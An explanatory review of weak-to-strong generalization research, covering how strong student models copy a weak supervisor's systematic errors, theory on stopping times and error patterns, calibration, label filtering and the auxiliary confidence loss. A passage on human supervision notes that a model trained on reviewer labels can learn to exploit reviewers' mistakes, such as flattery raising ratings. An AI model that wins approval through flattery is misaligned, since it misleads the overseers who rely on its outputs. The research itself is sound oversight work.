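Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty learning a smaller model's mistakes from limited fine-tuning data. The difficulty probably depends on the mistakes, since some follow simpler patterns than others.

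Higher accuracy alone would explain part of the drop in copied errors. If students' mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's, a rise in accuracy from 75% to 85% would lower the copied-error rate from 25% to 15%. The agreement rates that Burns and colleagues plot include this effect. On chess puzzles, though, agreement kept falling as students grew while their accuracy leveled off, so higher accuracy can't fully explain the drop there. Since a chess position allows many moves, some students may have replaced the supervisor's wrong moves with other wrong moves.

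Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by adding an "auxiliary confidence loss" to the training objective. This term rewards the student for answering confidently even when its answer contradicts the weak label. In effect, the student trains toward a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer, with its own answer weighted as much as 75% for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

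Agreement fell at the same time, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on these two-class tasks means the student copied fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The method didn't always help, and it sometimes hurt when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor.

### How copying grows during training

A student can also learn the task first and then drift toward its supervisor's answers. This would explain why accuracy in the OpenAI experiments often rose and then fell within one pass through the data when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Models usually overfit by memorizing examples they have seen many times. A student on its first pass hasn't seen any example twice, so it must be learning a more general pattern that hurts its accuracy, most likely the supervisor's systematic errors.

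A developer who could measure only agreement with the weak labels would mistake the change for progress. Partway through training, a student might match 90% of the supervisor's correct answers and 25% of its mistakes. If the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the student's accuracy would be 85.5% and its agreement 70.5%. If the student finished training like student A, its accuracy would fall to 78.5% while its agreement rose to 84.5%.

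Burns and colleagues estimated how much late copying lowers PGR by using ground truth to stop each student at its most accurate point. This raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modeling and, as mentioned above, by 0.15 on language tasks. Both figures may be slightly too high because each uses the best of several noisy scores. Even stopping at the best point left most of the gap on reward modeling unrecovered, so late copying seems to be only a small part of the problem on that task.

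The confidence loss also helped on language tasks with a wide gap between supervisor and student. Stopping training by ground truth instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 0.15 under ordinary fine-tuning, but by only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is the expected result if the added term keeps the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes.

#### Why there is a best time to stop

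Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive the whole training curve for a simple kind of neural network in which training changes only the last layer. The supervisor has a limited number of units, and the student has infinitely many. The student's error is the sum of two parts. The part that comes from what it hasn't yet learned about the task shrinks during training, while the part that comes from the supervisor's mistakes grows.

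At the start, the student has learned nothing. With unlimited training and data, its error becomes equal to the supervisor's. In between, its total error can be much lower than the supervisor's. On a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1, the student's error can at best be the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01.

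Oliveira and Paquette show that a well-chosen stopping time can achieve an improvement of this order on tasks with a single level of complexity. On tasks that mix simple and complex patterns, such an improvement may be impossible, because the best time to stop for one pattern is wrong for another. Their results for this network depend on an approximation that they support with simulations but don't fully prove.

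Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study a student that has limited data and learns its own features. Their artificial examples contain noise and either easy clues, hard clues or both. The supervisor can't use the hard clues, so it guesses on examples without easy ones. But it correctly labels most examples that contain both kinds, and the student can learn the hard clues from those. Oh and colleagues prove that, given enough weak labels, the student reaches a stage at which it labels every training example correctly, including the ones the supervisor mislabeled.

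Oh and colleagues don't prove that the student's accuracy later declines, but it does in their simulations. The supervisor was right on 85.1% of new examples. A student trained on 20,000 weak labels reached almost perfect accuracy, then got worse as it began to fit the wrong labels. In runs like this, accuracy often ended up close to the supervisor's or below it. They suggest that once the student fits the correctly labeled examples well, the mislabeled ones drive most of its further changes, and it starts to lose the hard clues it had learned.

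A student trained on only 75 weak labels matched all of them and did about as well as its supervisor on new examples, while one trained on 2,000 was more accurate than its supervisor. In the researchers' theory, too, a student can fit all its weak labels, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new examples. High agreement on the training examples is therefore a poor sign of copying, and experimenters need to measure agreement on new examples instead.

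Oh and colleagues also tried real images, asking whether pairs of handwritten digits were odd or even. They made the digits 4 to 9 very faint to serve as hard clues. With 500 weak labels, the student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor. It scored 2.4 points above with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points above with 2,500. This rise and fall in the gain fits the theory, but the students' scores had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points across five runs, so the evidence that extra weak labels reduced the gain is limited.

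#### Removing the wrong labels

If wrong labels cause the damage, removing them should help. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, using grade-school math problems and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to supervise one with 70 billion. They had the supervisor answer each problem ten times and kept only the problems on which it gave the same answer often enough. PGR rose from 0.07 to 0.99.

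The change looks more dramatic than it was because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only about 5.6 points. Still, the student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%, about three standard errors on a test of 1,319 problems. This is good evidence that the discarded labels were lowering the student's accuracy, but weaker evidence of copying, because wrong labels can harm a student without making it repeat the supervisor's particular mistakes.

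Stricter filters left more accurate labels, but past a certain point the student got worse. The supervisor was least consistent on hard problems, so the filter removed those first. On a set of harder math problems, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the strictest filter lowered the average rating from 3.48 to 2.66. Shi and colleagues partly reversed this by having the improved student answer the discarded problems, keeping its consistent answers, and training the original strong model again on the combined set. On the grade-school problems, accuracy rose by another 1.2 points, to 81.5%.

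## Which supervisor errors does a strong model copy?

A supervisor with 70% accuracy can make different kinds of errors. If three in ten questions on a math test involve negative numbers, it might get exactly those questions wrong every time, or it might get a random three in ten wrong. The number of wrong labels is the same either way, but a student would learn very different things from them.

If a supervisor mislabels a random 30% of yes-or-no questions, nothing in a question shows whether its label is wrong, so the student matches the most labels by answering every question correctly. If the supervisor instead always gets questions with negative numbers wrong, the student matches the most labels by getting them wrong too. More data helps the student learn the correct answers in the first case, but in the second it makes the wrong rule easier to learn.

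### Predictable mistakes and random ones

Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They ran each question through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the model's internal activations as a list of numbers, called features. They then trained the supervisors and the student as linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The supervisors could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any of the supervisors exactly by setting the remaining weights to zero.

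The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers, then labeled another 13,000 for the student. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisors. On test questions, it agreed with its supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues flipped some of the correct answers at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisors' labels. A student trained on these flipped labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

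In a third test, the researchers combined the two kinds of error. They had a supervisor that used 300 features label the questions, then flipped some of its labels at random. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so the student had recovered from the random errors but not from the supervisor's own.

This may explain why adding random noise to the weak labels didn't help in Burns and colleagues' main experiments. The students matched the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. The noise presumably averaged out and left the systematic errors in place.

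An experiment that simulates a weak supervisor by corrupting correct labels at random will probably show excellent weak-to-strong generalization, because random errors are the easiest kind to overcome. People's errors are probably harder to overcome, so the result may not carry over to human supervision.

### Different patterns at the same error rate

To compare more patterns, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each of their language datasets, all with the same error rate as a real small supervisor. They started from the correct answers and flipped the labels of:

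- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets, although each had the same number of wrong labels. Errors based on length follow a simple pattern, since a language model can easily learn to give the opposite answer whenever a text is long. The last set is closer to sabotage, because its labels are wrong where the strong model is most reliable.

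The error patterns also produced different training curves. When the longest examples had the wrong labels, students began to learn the errors much sooner than with labels from a real small model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. The best time to stop training therefore depends on the error pattern, which a developer without ground truth may not know.

Perhaps the most natural pattern is a supervisor that does well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. A developer might then train only on the easy questions, where the labels are reliable. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, training models on correct answers to puzzles below a chosen difficulty rating. They tested the models on the full range of puzzles and on those rated 2000 or higher. The models improved on the full range, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well as they had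 without any training, or slightly worse. The student still needed some guidance on hard puzzles, even though its labels contained no mistakes. On the language tasks, large models did often generalize well from easy examples.

### When copying takes no effort

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt and asked what the student thought. The student could match every weak label by repeating a word from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 under ordinary fine-tuning. With the confidence loss, which rewards a student for answering confidently even against the weak label, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

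The extra sentence didn't remove any of the strong model's knowledge. The student could still have learned to answer the questions, but copying was easier and matched the labels better. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, and its results varied so much that the average doesn't reliably describe any one task. The average may be poor because rewarding a student for confidence in its own answers also rewards confident copying once it has begun to repeat the supervisor's answers.

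Training data doesn't normally include the supervisor's answer in the question, but a model that could predict that answer almost perfectly would be in nearly the same position as one that was shown it. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the supervisor's labels will generalize worse.

### The part of an error that the student keeps

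Theoretical work explains these results by what the student can represent. A student trained to match its supervisor copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest.

In a simple map analogy, the correct answer is a point on an east-west road, and the student can move only along that road. The supervisor is 1 mile east and 2 miles north of the correct point, so its squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student gets as close to the supervisor as it can by stopping 1 mile east of the correct point, where its squared error is 1. It copies the supervisor's eastward error but not the northward one, because it can't leave the road.

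If the supervisor instead stands 2 miles east and 1 mile north of the correct point, its squared error is still 5, but the student ends up 2 miles east of that point, with a squared error of 4. In a real task, each direction on the map would represent a pattern in the answers, such as a tendency to approve long programs.

Li and Cai give an example with the same structure. It has two cases, and the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both. The student's squared error is 3 when the larger part of the supervisor's error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when the larger part lies within it. Nothing else differs between the cases. The map gives the same numbers if the correct point is also some distance above the road, which adds 2 to the student's squared error in both cases. The student with an error of 6 is worse than its supervisor because it keeps most of the supervisor's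 error and also can't fully represent the task.

A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better one to learn from. A supervisor 1 mile east and 5 miles north has a squared error of 26 but leaves the student with a squared error of only 1. A supervisor 2 miles east, on the road itself, has a squared error of 4, and the student keeps all of it. Li and Cai prove that a developer who combines supervisors according to their own errors can do arbitrarily worse than one who considers which errors the student will keep. Their proofs cover a student whose outputs depend linearly on its labels, which isn't true of a fine-tuned language model, so the formulas are only a guide for real systems.

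The picture suggests a problem with more capable students, because a student that could represent any function would match its supervisor exactly, errors included, unless something else constrained it. The SciQ probes were close to this case, since they could represent everything their supervisors could.

### Mistakes learned from unbalanced data

A supervisor's systematic errors often come from its training examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) illustrates this with a model that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so the model may rely on the background and misjudge a cow in a desert. The background is spuriously correlated with the animal, meaning that it usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Photographs with unusual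 backgrounds are called the minority group.

Whether the student improves depends on how common this group is in the photographs the supervisor learned from and in those it labels for the student. In a simplified regression model, Liu and colleagues find that the student always improves on its supervisor, given enough weak labels, if the two shares are equal, but may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels if they differ.

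The formulas are short in the simplest case, where the student and the supervisor represent backgrounds in entirely different ways. Each model's error then has a part that comes from the spurious correlation, and up to a common factor these parts are:

supervisor: (minority share in the test − minority share in the supervisor's data)²

student: (minority share in the student's data − minority share in the supervisor's data)²

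Suppose unusual backgrounds make up 40% of the supervisor's photographs, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The supervisor's part is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 and the student's is (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09, nine times as large. If the two groups look different enough, this difference outweighs the student's other advantages. If 40% of the student's photographs also had unusual backgrounds, the student's part would be zero. In effect, the student takes on the error the supervisor made in labeling the student's photographs, and the supervisor does best when their mix is like the one it learned from.

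Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on four image datasets, including birds against different backgrounds and cats and dogs in indoor or outdoor scenes. They used existing vision models and trained only the final layer. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student gained more as its own images became more balanced. But when the supervisor had learned from data with few or no minority images, the student gained most from images that were just as unbalanced, and a more representative set made it worse.

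#### Retraining on confident answers

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues trained the student a second time, using only the images on which it was most confident after the first round. They also changed the loss, which measures how badly the student's answer fits a label. Ordinary cross-entropy loss grows without limit as the student gives the label a lower probability, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect. Their replacement, generalized cross-entropy, is:

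loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q at 0.5, for example, the loss on one label cannot exceed 2, so no single wrong label can dominate the total loss.

The second round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons between pairs of models. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the four datasets. On the bird images, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms.

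The method needs no information about which images belong to the minority. But when the supervisor's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, choosing confident examples removed many of the minority images. Part of the improvement therefore came from making the student's data more like the supervisor's. That prevents some wrong labels from doing harm but leaves the student with fewer examples of the unusual cases.

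Other attempts to filter labels have had mixed results. EleutherAI trained probes on the strong model's activations and dropped the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with them. Students trained on the remaining labels did worse than students given ordinary weak-to-strong training. *Trust Functions* (2026) trained a network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct. On tasks covering world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students that learned only from the trusted labels matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on ground truth. Developers can't read a person's activations, so they would need other clues to filter human labels.

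### How the number of weak labels affects copying

A student that could represent its supervisor exactly may still have too few labels to copy it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a case where the student and supervisor are the same kind of linear model and train in the same way, without stopping early. If each input has 400 numbers, the model has 400 weights. With 400 or more weak labels, the student has enough equations to solve for every weight, and it becomes identical to its supervisor.

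With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the student takes the one with the smallest weights overall. The student therefore keeps only part of what the supervisor learned, and tends to keep more in the directions along which the inputs vary most. If the supervisor is more reliable in those directions, the student can lose more of the supervisor's errors than of its knowledge, and so outperform it.

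In one simulation with 400 weights, the student did worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 weak labels and better with more, until the advantage disappeared at 400 labels. In another, where the supervisor's data was noisier, the student did better with one or two weak labels, worse with about 3 to 29, and better again after that. The theory closely matched the simulations, but the exact ranges depend on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary.

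Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied students that can use more features than their supervisors. In one example, the supervisor has 16 features, the student has 320, and each input again consists of 400 numbers. By their formulas, the student beats its supervisor with roughly 45 to 143 weak labels, loses to it with more than that, and beats it again with more than about 650. In this last range, extra labels keep helping because 320 features are too few to reproduce the supervisor in full. In this model, the student would copy the supervisor exactly if it had more than 400 features and more than 400 labels, but not if it met only one of those conditions.

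Language models may behave similarly. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. The study didn't explain why this happened.

More labels can also make a student less likely to copy its supervisor's errors. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, construct a case in which the supervisor's labels are barely better than guesses and the student could represent the supervisor perfectly. With too few weak labels, the student also guesses, but it becomes almost perfectly accurate once the number of labels grows fast enough. The student succeeds because its features emphasize the true pattern more than the supervisor's do, while the supervisor's errors are spread thinly over many minor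 features. The student also has far more features than labels, so the labels never fully determine its weights. So a student able to copy its supervisor won't necessarily do so, but this result depends on errors that are much less concentrated than a fixed human misconception would be.

### Would stronger models copy human mistakes more?

In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this trend to continue up to superhuman models. Their students had learned from text written largely by people, and had no particular reason to be good at predicting what a small language model would get wrong. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Human mistakes could then be easier for them to copy, in which case the 2023 results would be too optimistic.

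Shi and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that strong models overfit because they fit labels so well, including wrong ones. They raised PGR by improving both the weak labels and the set of training questions, because filtering out wrong labels alone can leave the student doing poorly on hard questions. That result doesn't show that a larger student would copy more errors.

Pretraining a larger model improves both its knowledge of the task and its ability to predict the supervisor. In the 2023 experiments, task knowledge seems to have improved faster. With human supervisors, the ability to predict the supervisor could improve much faster than it did there, and nobody can infer from experiments with small-model supervisors which of the two would improve faster.

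#### A Bayesian argument about the limit

In Bayesian terms, the student assigns probabilities to different explanations of its labels. A larger model can contain every hypothesis that a smaller one has and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose a supervisor is uncertain whether sarcastic comments count as abusive, and labels each one by an even coin toss. A student whose only hypotheses are "sarcasm is abusive" and "sarcasm is not abusive" has both of the supervisor's, but neither explains the mixed labels. To imitate the supervisor, it also needs the hypothesis that each label is a coin toss. The student may therefore have to be much more capable than the supervisor before it can copy the supervisor well.

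One objection is that this trains the student to imitate something that doesn't match the supervisor's judgment, which is that one of the two rules is right. If the supervisor applied either rule throughout, its labels would be consistent. The objection is stronger when a supervisor keeps to one rule than when it labels each comment separately, as models usually do in these experiments. In the OpenAI chess tests, however, the supervisor always gave its most likely move, so random choices couldn't have made it harder to copy.

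A sufficiently capable student should eventually learn to copy the supervisor's errors, even if copying them is difficult at first. Suppose the student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that its training labels follow the truth rather than the supervisor's habits. If each mistaken label doubles the odds in favor of the habits, the two become about equally likely after ten mistakes, and the habits become about 1,000 times more likely after twenty. Better prior knowledge of the task only delays this, as long as the student has a good model of the supervisor and continues to see mistaken labels.

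One proposed solution is to limit the total influence of the weak labels. If each mistaken label had half the influence of the one before, together they could multiply the odds by at most 4, and the truth would remain favored by at least 250 to 1. Giving every label the same smaller influence would slow the change in the odds but not limit it. But a limit would also restrict what the student can learn from correct labels, and someone would have to set it without knowing how often the supervisor is wrong.

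#### What kind of mistakes do people make?

Human errors are probably a mixture of patterns. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) criticizes the common practice of treating labeling errors as random or adversarial and correcting them afterwards. It considers three sources of error: ambiguous items, systematic tendencies of particular annotators, and factors that vary within one person. A strong model can learn a consistent tendency more easily than errors from lapses of attention, which are close to random label flips. If several people label the data, their individual tendencies may partly cancel out, but a misconception they all share would not.

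On subjective tasks, what counts as a mistake can also be unclear. People may reasonably disagree about whether a comment is hateful, so there may be no single correct label. If the task is to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, imitating that person is partly the goal. Imitation becomes a failure when the person prefers a reply because of something they would reject on reflection, such as flattery or a false claim they didn't notice.

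Training on a reviewer's labels rewards a model only for predicting what the reviewer will say, whether or not the reviewer is right. The better the model predicts the reviewer, the more closely it can copy the reviewer's mistakes. The model might also be able to predict when the reviewer is wrong, for example when flattery raises a rating without improving the answer. In principle it could use this to avoid the reviewer's mistakes, but the developer would have to find a way to elicit that prediction.

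Anthropic's 2026 experiments used newer models, but the supervisor was again a small language model, so they don't resolve the dispute. Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest available models. Researchers could train student models of several sizes on the same set of children's labels and measure how the rate of copied errors changes with model size. Adults could supply the ground truth because the questions would be easy for them.

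## What would confidence look like in a model that predicts its supervisor?

Counting copied mistakes ignores whether the student gave each one 51% or 99% probability. These probabilities are informative because a student that has learned to predict its supervisor should be most confident where the supervisor's answer is easiest to predict, even if that answer is wrong. Whether a developer can use this depends on what the student's confidence represents after training, which varies with the kind of label and the loss function.

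### What the student's probabilities converge to

Most of these experiments train the student by minimizing cross-entropy. If the weak label is "yes" and the student gives "yes" a probability of q, the loss is −log q. Suppose the student can't tell a group of questions apart, and the supervisor answers "yes" to a share m of them. The average loss on the group is:

−m × log q − (1 − m) × log(1 − q)

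This is lowest at q = m. So with enough data and training, the student's probability for "yes" becomes the probability that the supervisor would say "yes" to that kind of question. The correct answer does not appear in the formula. With soft labels, m is the supervisor's average probability for "yes". In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that, for a wide family of losses, the best prediction is the average label.

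Real students stop short of this point because their data and training time are limited, but training pushes their confidence toward it.

### Random errors and a consistent error

Two hypothetical supervisors each label 80% of texts correctly and give only yes-or-no answers. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other always gets the longest 20% of texts wrong. Each has a student that has all the data it needs and can recognize both the correct answer and the length of a text.

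| | Supervisor errs at random | Supervisor errs on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Student's average confidence | 80% | almost 100% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 80% | almost 100% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −20 points | about +20 points |

With random errors, the student classifies every text correctly but gives the correct class a probability of only 0.8. If it gave 0.99 instead, its average loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.93, because one label in five is wrong. With the consistent error, the student gives its answer a probability near 1 on every text, including the long ones that it gets wrong.

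Both students are perfectly calibrated to the weak labels, so their confidence matches how often the labels agree with them. Measured against the truth, both are 20 points off, in opposite directions. The average confidence of any student calibrated to plain weak labels equals its agreement with the supervisor. By the earlier rule for agreement on two-class tasks, such a student is overconfident exactly when it copies more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Students A and B from the earlier example both score 78.5%, but A's average confidence would be 84.5% and B's 70.5%. A developer could measure both averages without ground truth, but would need it to learn that A is overconfident and B is underconfident.

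The student's confidence also need not match the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.55 on every long text. Hard labels keep the wrong answer and drop the probability, so the student becomes almost certain of the mistake. Soft labels would train the student to output 0.55. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and reward modeling and hard labels for chess, so the same confidence level means different things in different parts of their results.

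### What calibration studies have found

Few studies have measured how well students are calibrated after training on weak labels. In the most direct one, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to pick the more harmless of two responses, with the smaller models in each family supervising the larger ones. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

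Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. When Yao and colleagues trained students for more passes through the data, accuracy and calibration error both fell toward the supervisor's. The smallest GPT-2 model, used as a supervisor, had an accuracy of 90.95% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042. The largest GPT-2 student eventually became less accurate than this supervisor, even as its calibration improved. Calibration can therefore improve while a student learns to imitate its supervisor, and a developer who watched only the calibration error would have thought training was going well.

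Yao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the two models' calibration can differ. For two classes, it is:

difference in ECE ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

Here d is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's and can be computed without ground truth. An exact copy has d = 0 and the same calibration error as its supervisor. But the limit is loose: for example, if the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 80% and the student gives it 74%, d is about 0.01, and the limit allows their calibration errors to differ by 0.10, more than twice the GPT-2 supervisor's calibration error.

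Good calibration is not evidence of success. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. A student that reproduced those soft labels exactly would also be well calibrated, but no more accurate than its supervisor.

Research on distillation, in which a model learns from another, usually larger model, suggests that calibration often carries over but not always. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), image classifiers learned from supervisors using blended pairs of images. The students closely matched the accuracy and calibration of supervisors that were accurate and well calibrated, and they were better calibrated than overconfident supervisors. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that a student can rank the possible answers as its supervisor does and still be poorly calibrated. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes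 the transfer of calibration to smaller students as largely untested for AI agents, which act over many steps.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that once cross-entropy training has converged, the student's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, equals its loss on the training data. In the example with random errors, both are 0.50. By this account, a converged student is very confident on its training data only if it predicts the labels well. The result may not hold exactly for weak-to-strong students, which often stop after one or two passes through the data, and it doesn't cover questions outside the training data.

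### Patterns that would suggest a model of the supervisor

A model that predicts its supervisor might have confidence that rises and falls with the supervisor's from question to question. A developer can check this without ground truth by comparing the two models' probabilities on new questions. In the closest published test, Burns and colleagues found that larger students matched the supervisor's mistakes less, whether the researchers compared answers or probabilities. They used ground truth to find the mistakes, and did not report how closely the student's confidence matched the supervisor's from question to question.

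The strong model's confidence can follow the supervisor's for two harmless reasons. Soft labels transmit the supervisor's confidence by design, and some questions are difficult for both models. Training on hard labels removes the first cause. To check for the second, a developer could measure the strong model's confidence on the same questions before fine-tuning. If it already followed the supervisor's, the weak labels can't be the reason.

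High student confidence on the supervisor's confident mistakes would be more worrying, because a reviewer would have no reason from either model's confidence to recheck the answer. Finding those mistakes requires ground truth, and no published weak-to-strong experiment appears to report students' confidence on them separately. Like other shared mistakes, they could come from a misleading question or an error in the answer key, and a ceiling model helps rule these out. If the ceiling model is confidently right where the student and supervisor are both confidently wrong, the student probably learned the mistake from the weak labels.

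A student that predicts its supervisor should also be better calibrated to the weak labels than to the truth. A developer can measure calibration error against the weak labels without collecting new ones, but needs audited labels to measure it against the truth. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) measured calibration to the supervisor in ordinary distillation. Students trained only on the supervisor's most likely answers were calibrated to those answers, but students trained on its full probabilities were not. This follows from the training objective, since a soft label of 0.7 trains the student to give an answer a probability of 0.7 even if the supervisor would choose that answer every time.

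The student in the example with random errors also shows this pattern, although it answers every question correctly. Whether a student is overconfident or underconfident relative to the truth is therefore more informative than the size of the error, and only overconfidence suggests copying. But a student can also be overconfident on new questions because it has memorized its training labels.

Unlabeled data can sometimes replace the audited labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang et al., 2026) shows how to detect that two models can't both be calibrated. In the paper's example, two models predict whether an investment will double. One gives a 10% chance in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half, which averages 40%. The other always gives 50%, so they can't both be right about the overall rate. If a developer has good reason to think the supervisor is calibrated,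 a contradiction like this shows the student is not. However, a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly would pass, because the two would never contradict each other.

Finally, a developer could make a change that sways the supervisor but doesn't affect the correct answer, such as adding a confident closing sentence to an essay, and see whether the student's answer changes too. This test needs no ground truth for individual questions, although someone has to know that the change is irrelevant. It is more targeted than rephrasing a question, because the developer chooses a change known to affect the supervisor.

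Nobody seems to have run this test on weak-to-strong students with cues of this kind. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt and students mostly repeated it. A shift in the student's answers could be justified if the cue carries real information, for example if confident essays are more often correct. The strong model may also have learned the same sensitivity in pretraining, which a test before fine-tuning would show. With human supervisors, a developer can only test cues that somebody has noticed, and would have no cue to try for a misconception that everyone shares.

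### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

If confidence separated a supervisor's correct labels from its mistakes, a developer could keep the confident labels and discard the rest. Burns and colleagues tried this by training students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor labeled most confidently. On both language tasks and chess, the filter helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

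*Trust Functions* reports similar results with newer models. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, it compared students trained on the supervisor's most confident labels with students trained on randomly chosen ones. Across eight pairings of supervisor and student, the difference in average accuracy ranged from −0.3 to +0.4 points. Measuring the supervisor's confidence after showing it five worked examples did better, with gains of 0.4 to 3.2 points. On math problems, the paper also tested the confidence the supervisor stated when asked. In all four pairings, students trained on the labels with the highest stated confidence did slightly worse than students trained on randomly chosen labels.

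These gains are probably small partly because the filter removes uncertain mistakes, many of which follow no pattern and would average out anyway for a student with enough data. Confident mistakes, which are probably more often systematic, pass the filter. *Trust Functions* also points out that scores based on a model's outputs often put high trust in confident errors. The filter that worked in that project used the supervisor's internal activations. Discarding 80% or more of the examples, as Burns and colleagues did, also leaves the student with less data and probably fewer hard questions.

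### A loss that rewards the student's own confidence

The auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used to reduce copying relies on the student's confidence instead of the supervisor's. In full, it is:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own hardened answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and "hardened" means the student's current probability is converted to a "yes" or "no". The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. It starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, so the student initially learns only from the weak labels. The final weight was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

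The threshold between "yes" and "no" is set in each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's answers count as "yes", which matches the balanced datasets, rather than being fixed at 0.5. Without this kind of rule, a student that leaned toward "yes" could reinforce that leaning until it answered "yes" to every question. The rule made little difference in most cases but helped considerably in a few.

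The two terms together are equivalent to a single cross-entropy loss with a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened answer

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which counts as a "yes". Ordinary training would pull the student down toward 0.3. With a weight of 0.5 on the student's own answer, the target is 0.65. With a weight of 0.75 it is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "yes" even though the supervisor favors "no". At that weight, even a weak label of 0 would give a target of 0.75, so the label on one example can't reverse the student's answer to it, provided the threshold stays near 0.5. This also holds when the student's answer is wrong, so a mistake the student learns early may persist.

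#### Where it helped and where it failed

The confidence loss raised median PGR on language tasks to nearly 80% at the widest gap between supervisor and student, and on many datasets students recovered almost all of the performance gap. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is good evidence that the loss did more than make them more confident in the same answers.

The loss failed when the gap between the models was narrow, and it also helped little, or did harm, on datasets where larger models performed worse even when trained on correct labels. The balancing rule is practical only when there are few possible answers, which excludes most writing and coding tasks. Burns and colleagues also tried simpler losses that only pushed the student's probabilities away from 0.5. These generally performed worse in fine-tuning and gave poor results when one class was much more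 common than the other.

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with a weight of 0.5 on its pair of Qwen and Llama models. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, the confidence loss would win on at least 16 only about once in 75 tries. But tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so cross-entropy probably won by a wide margin on some of the other datasets. EleutherAI concludes that the evidence that the confidence loss typically helps is weak. It also estimates that its models were in the size range where the original experiments found little effect, so its result doesn't contradict the large gains they found with wider gaps between the weak and strong models.

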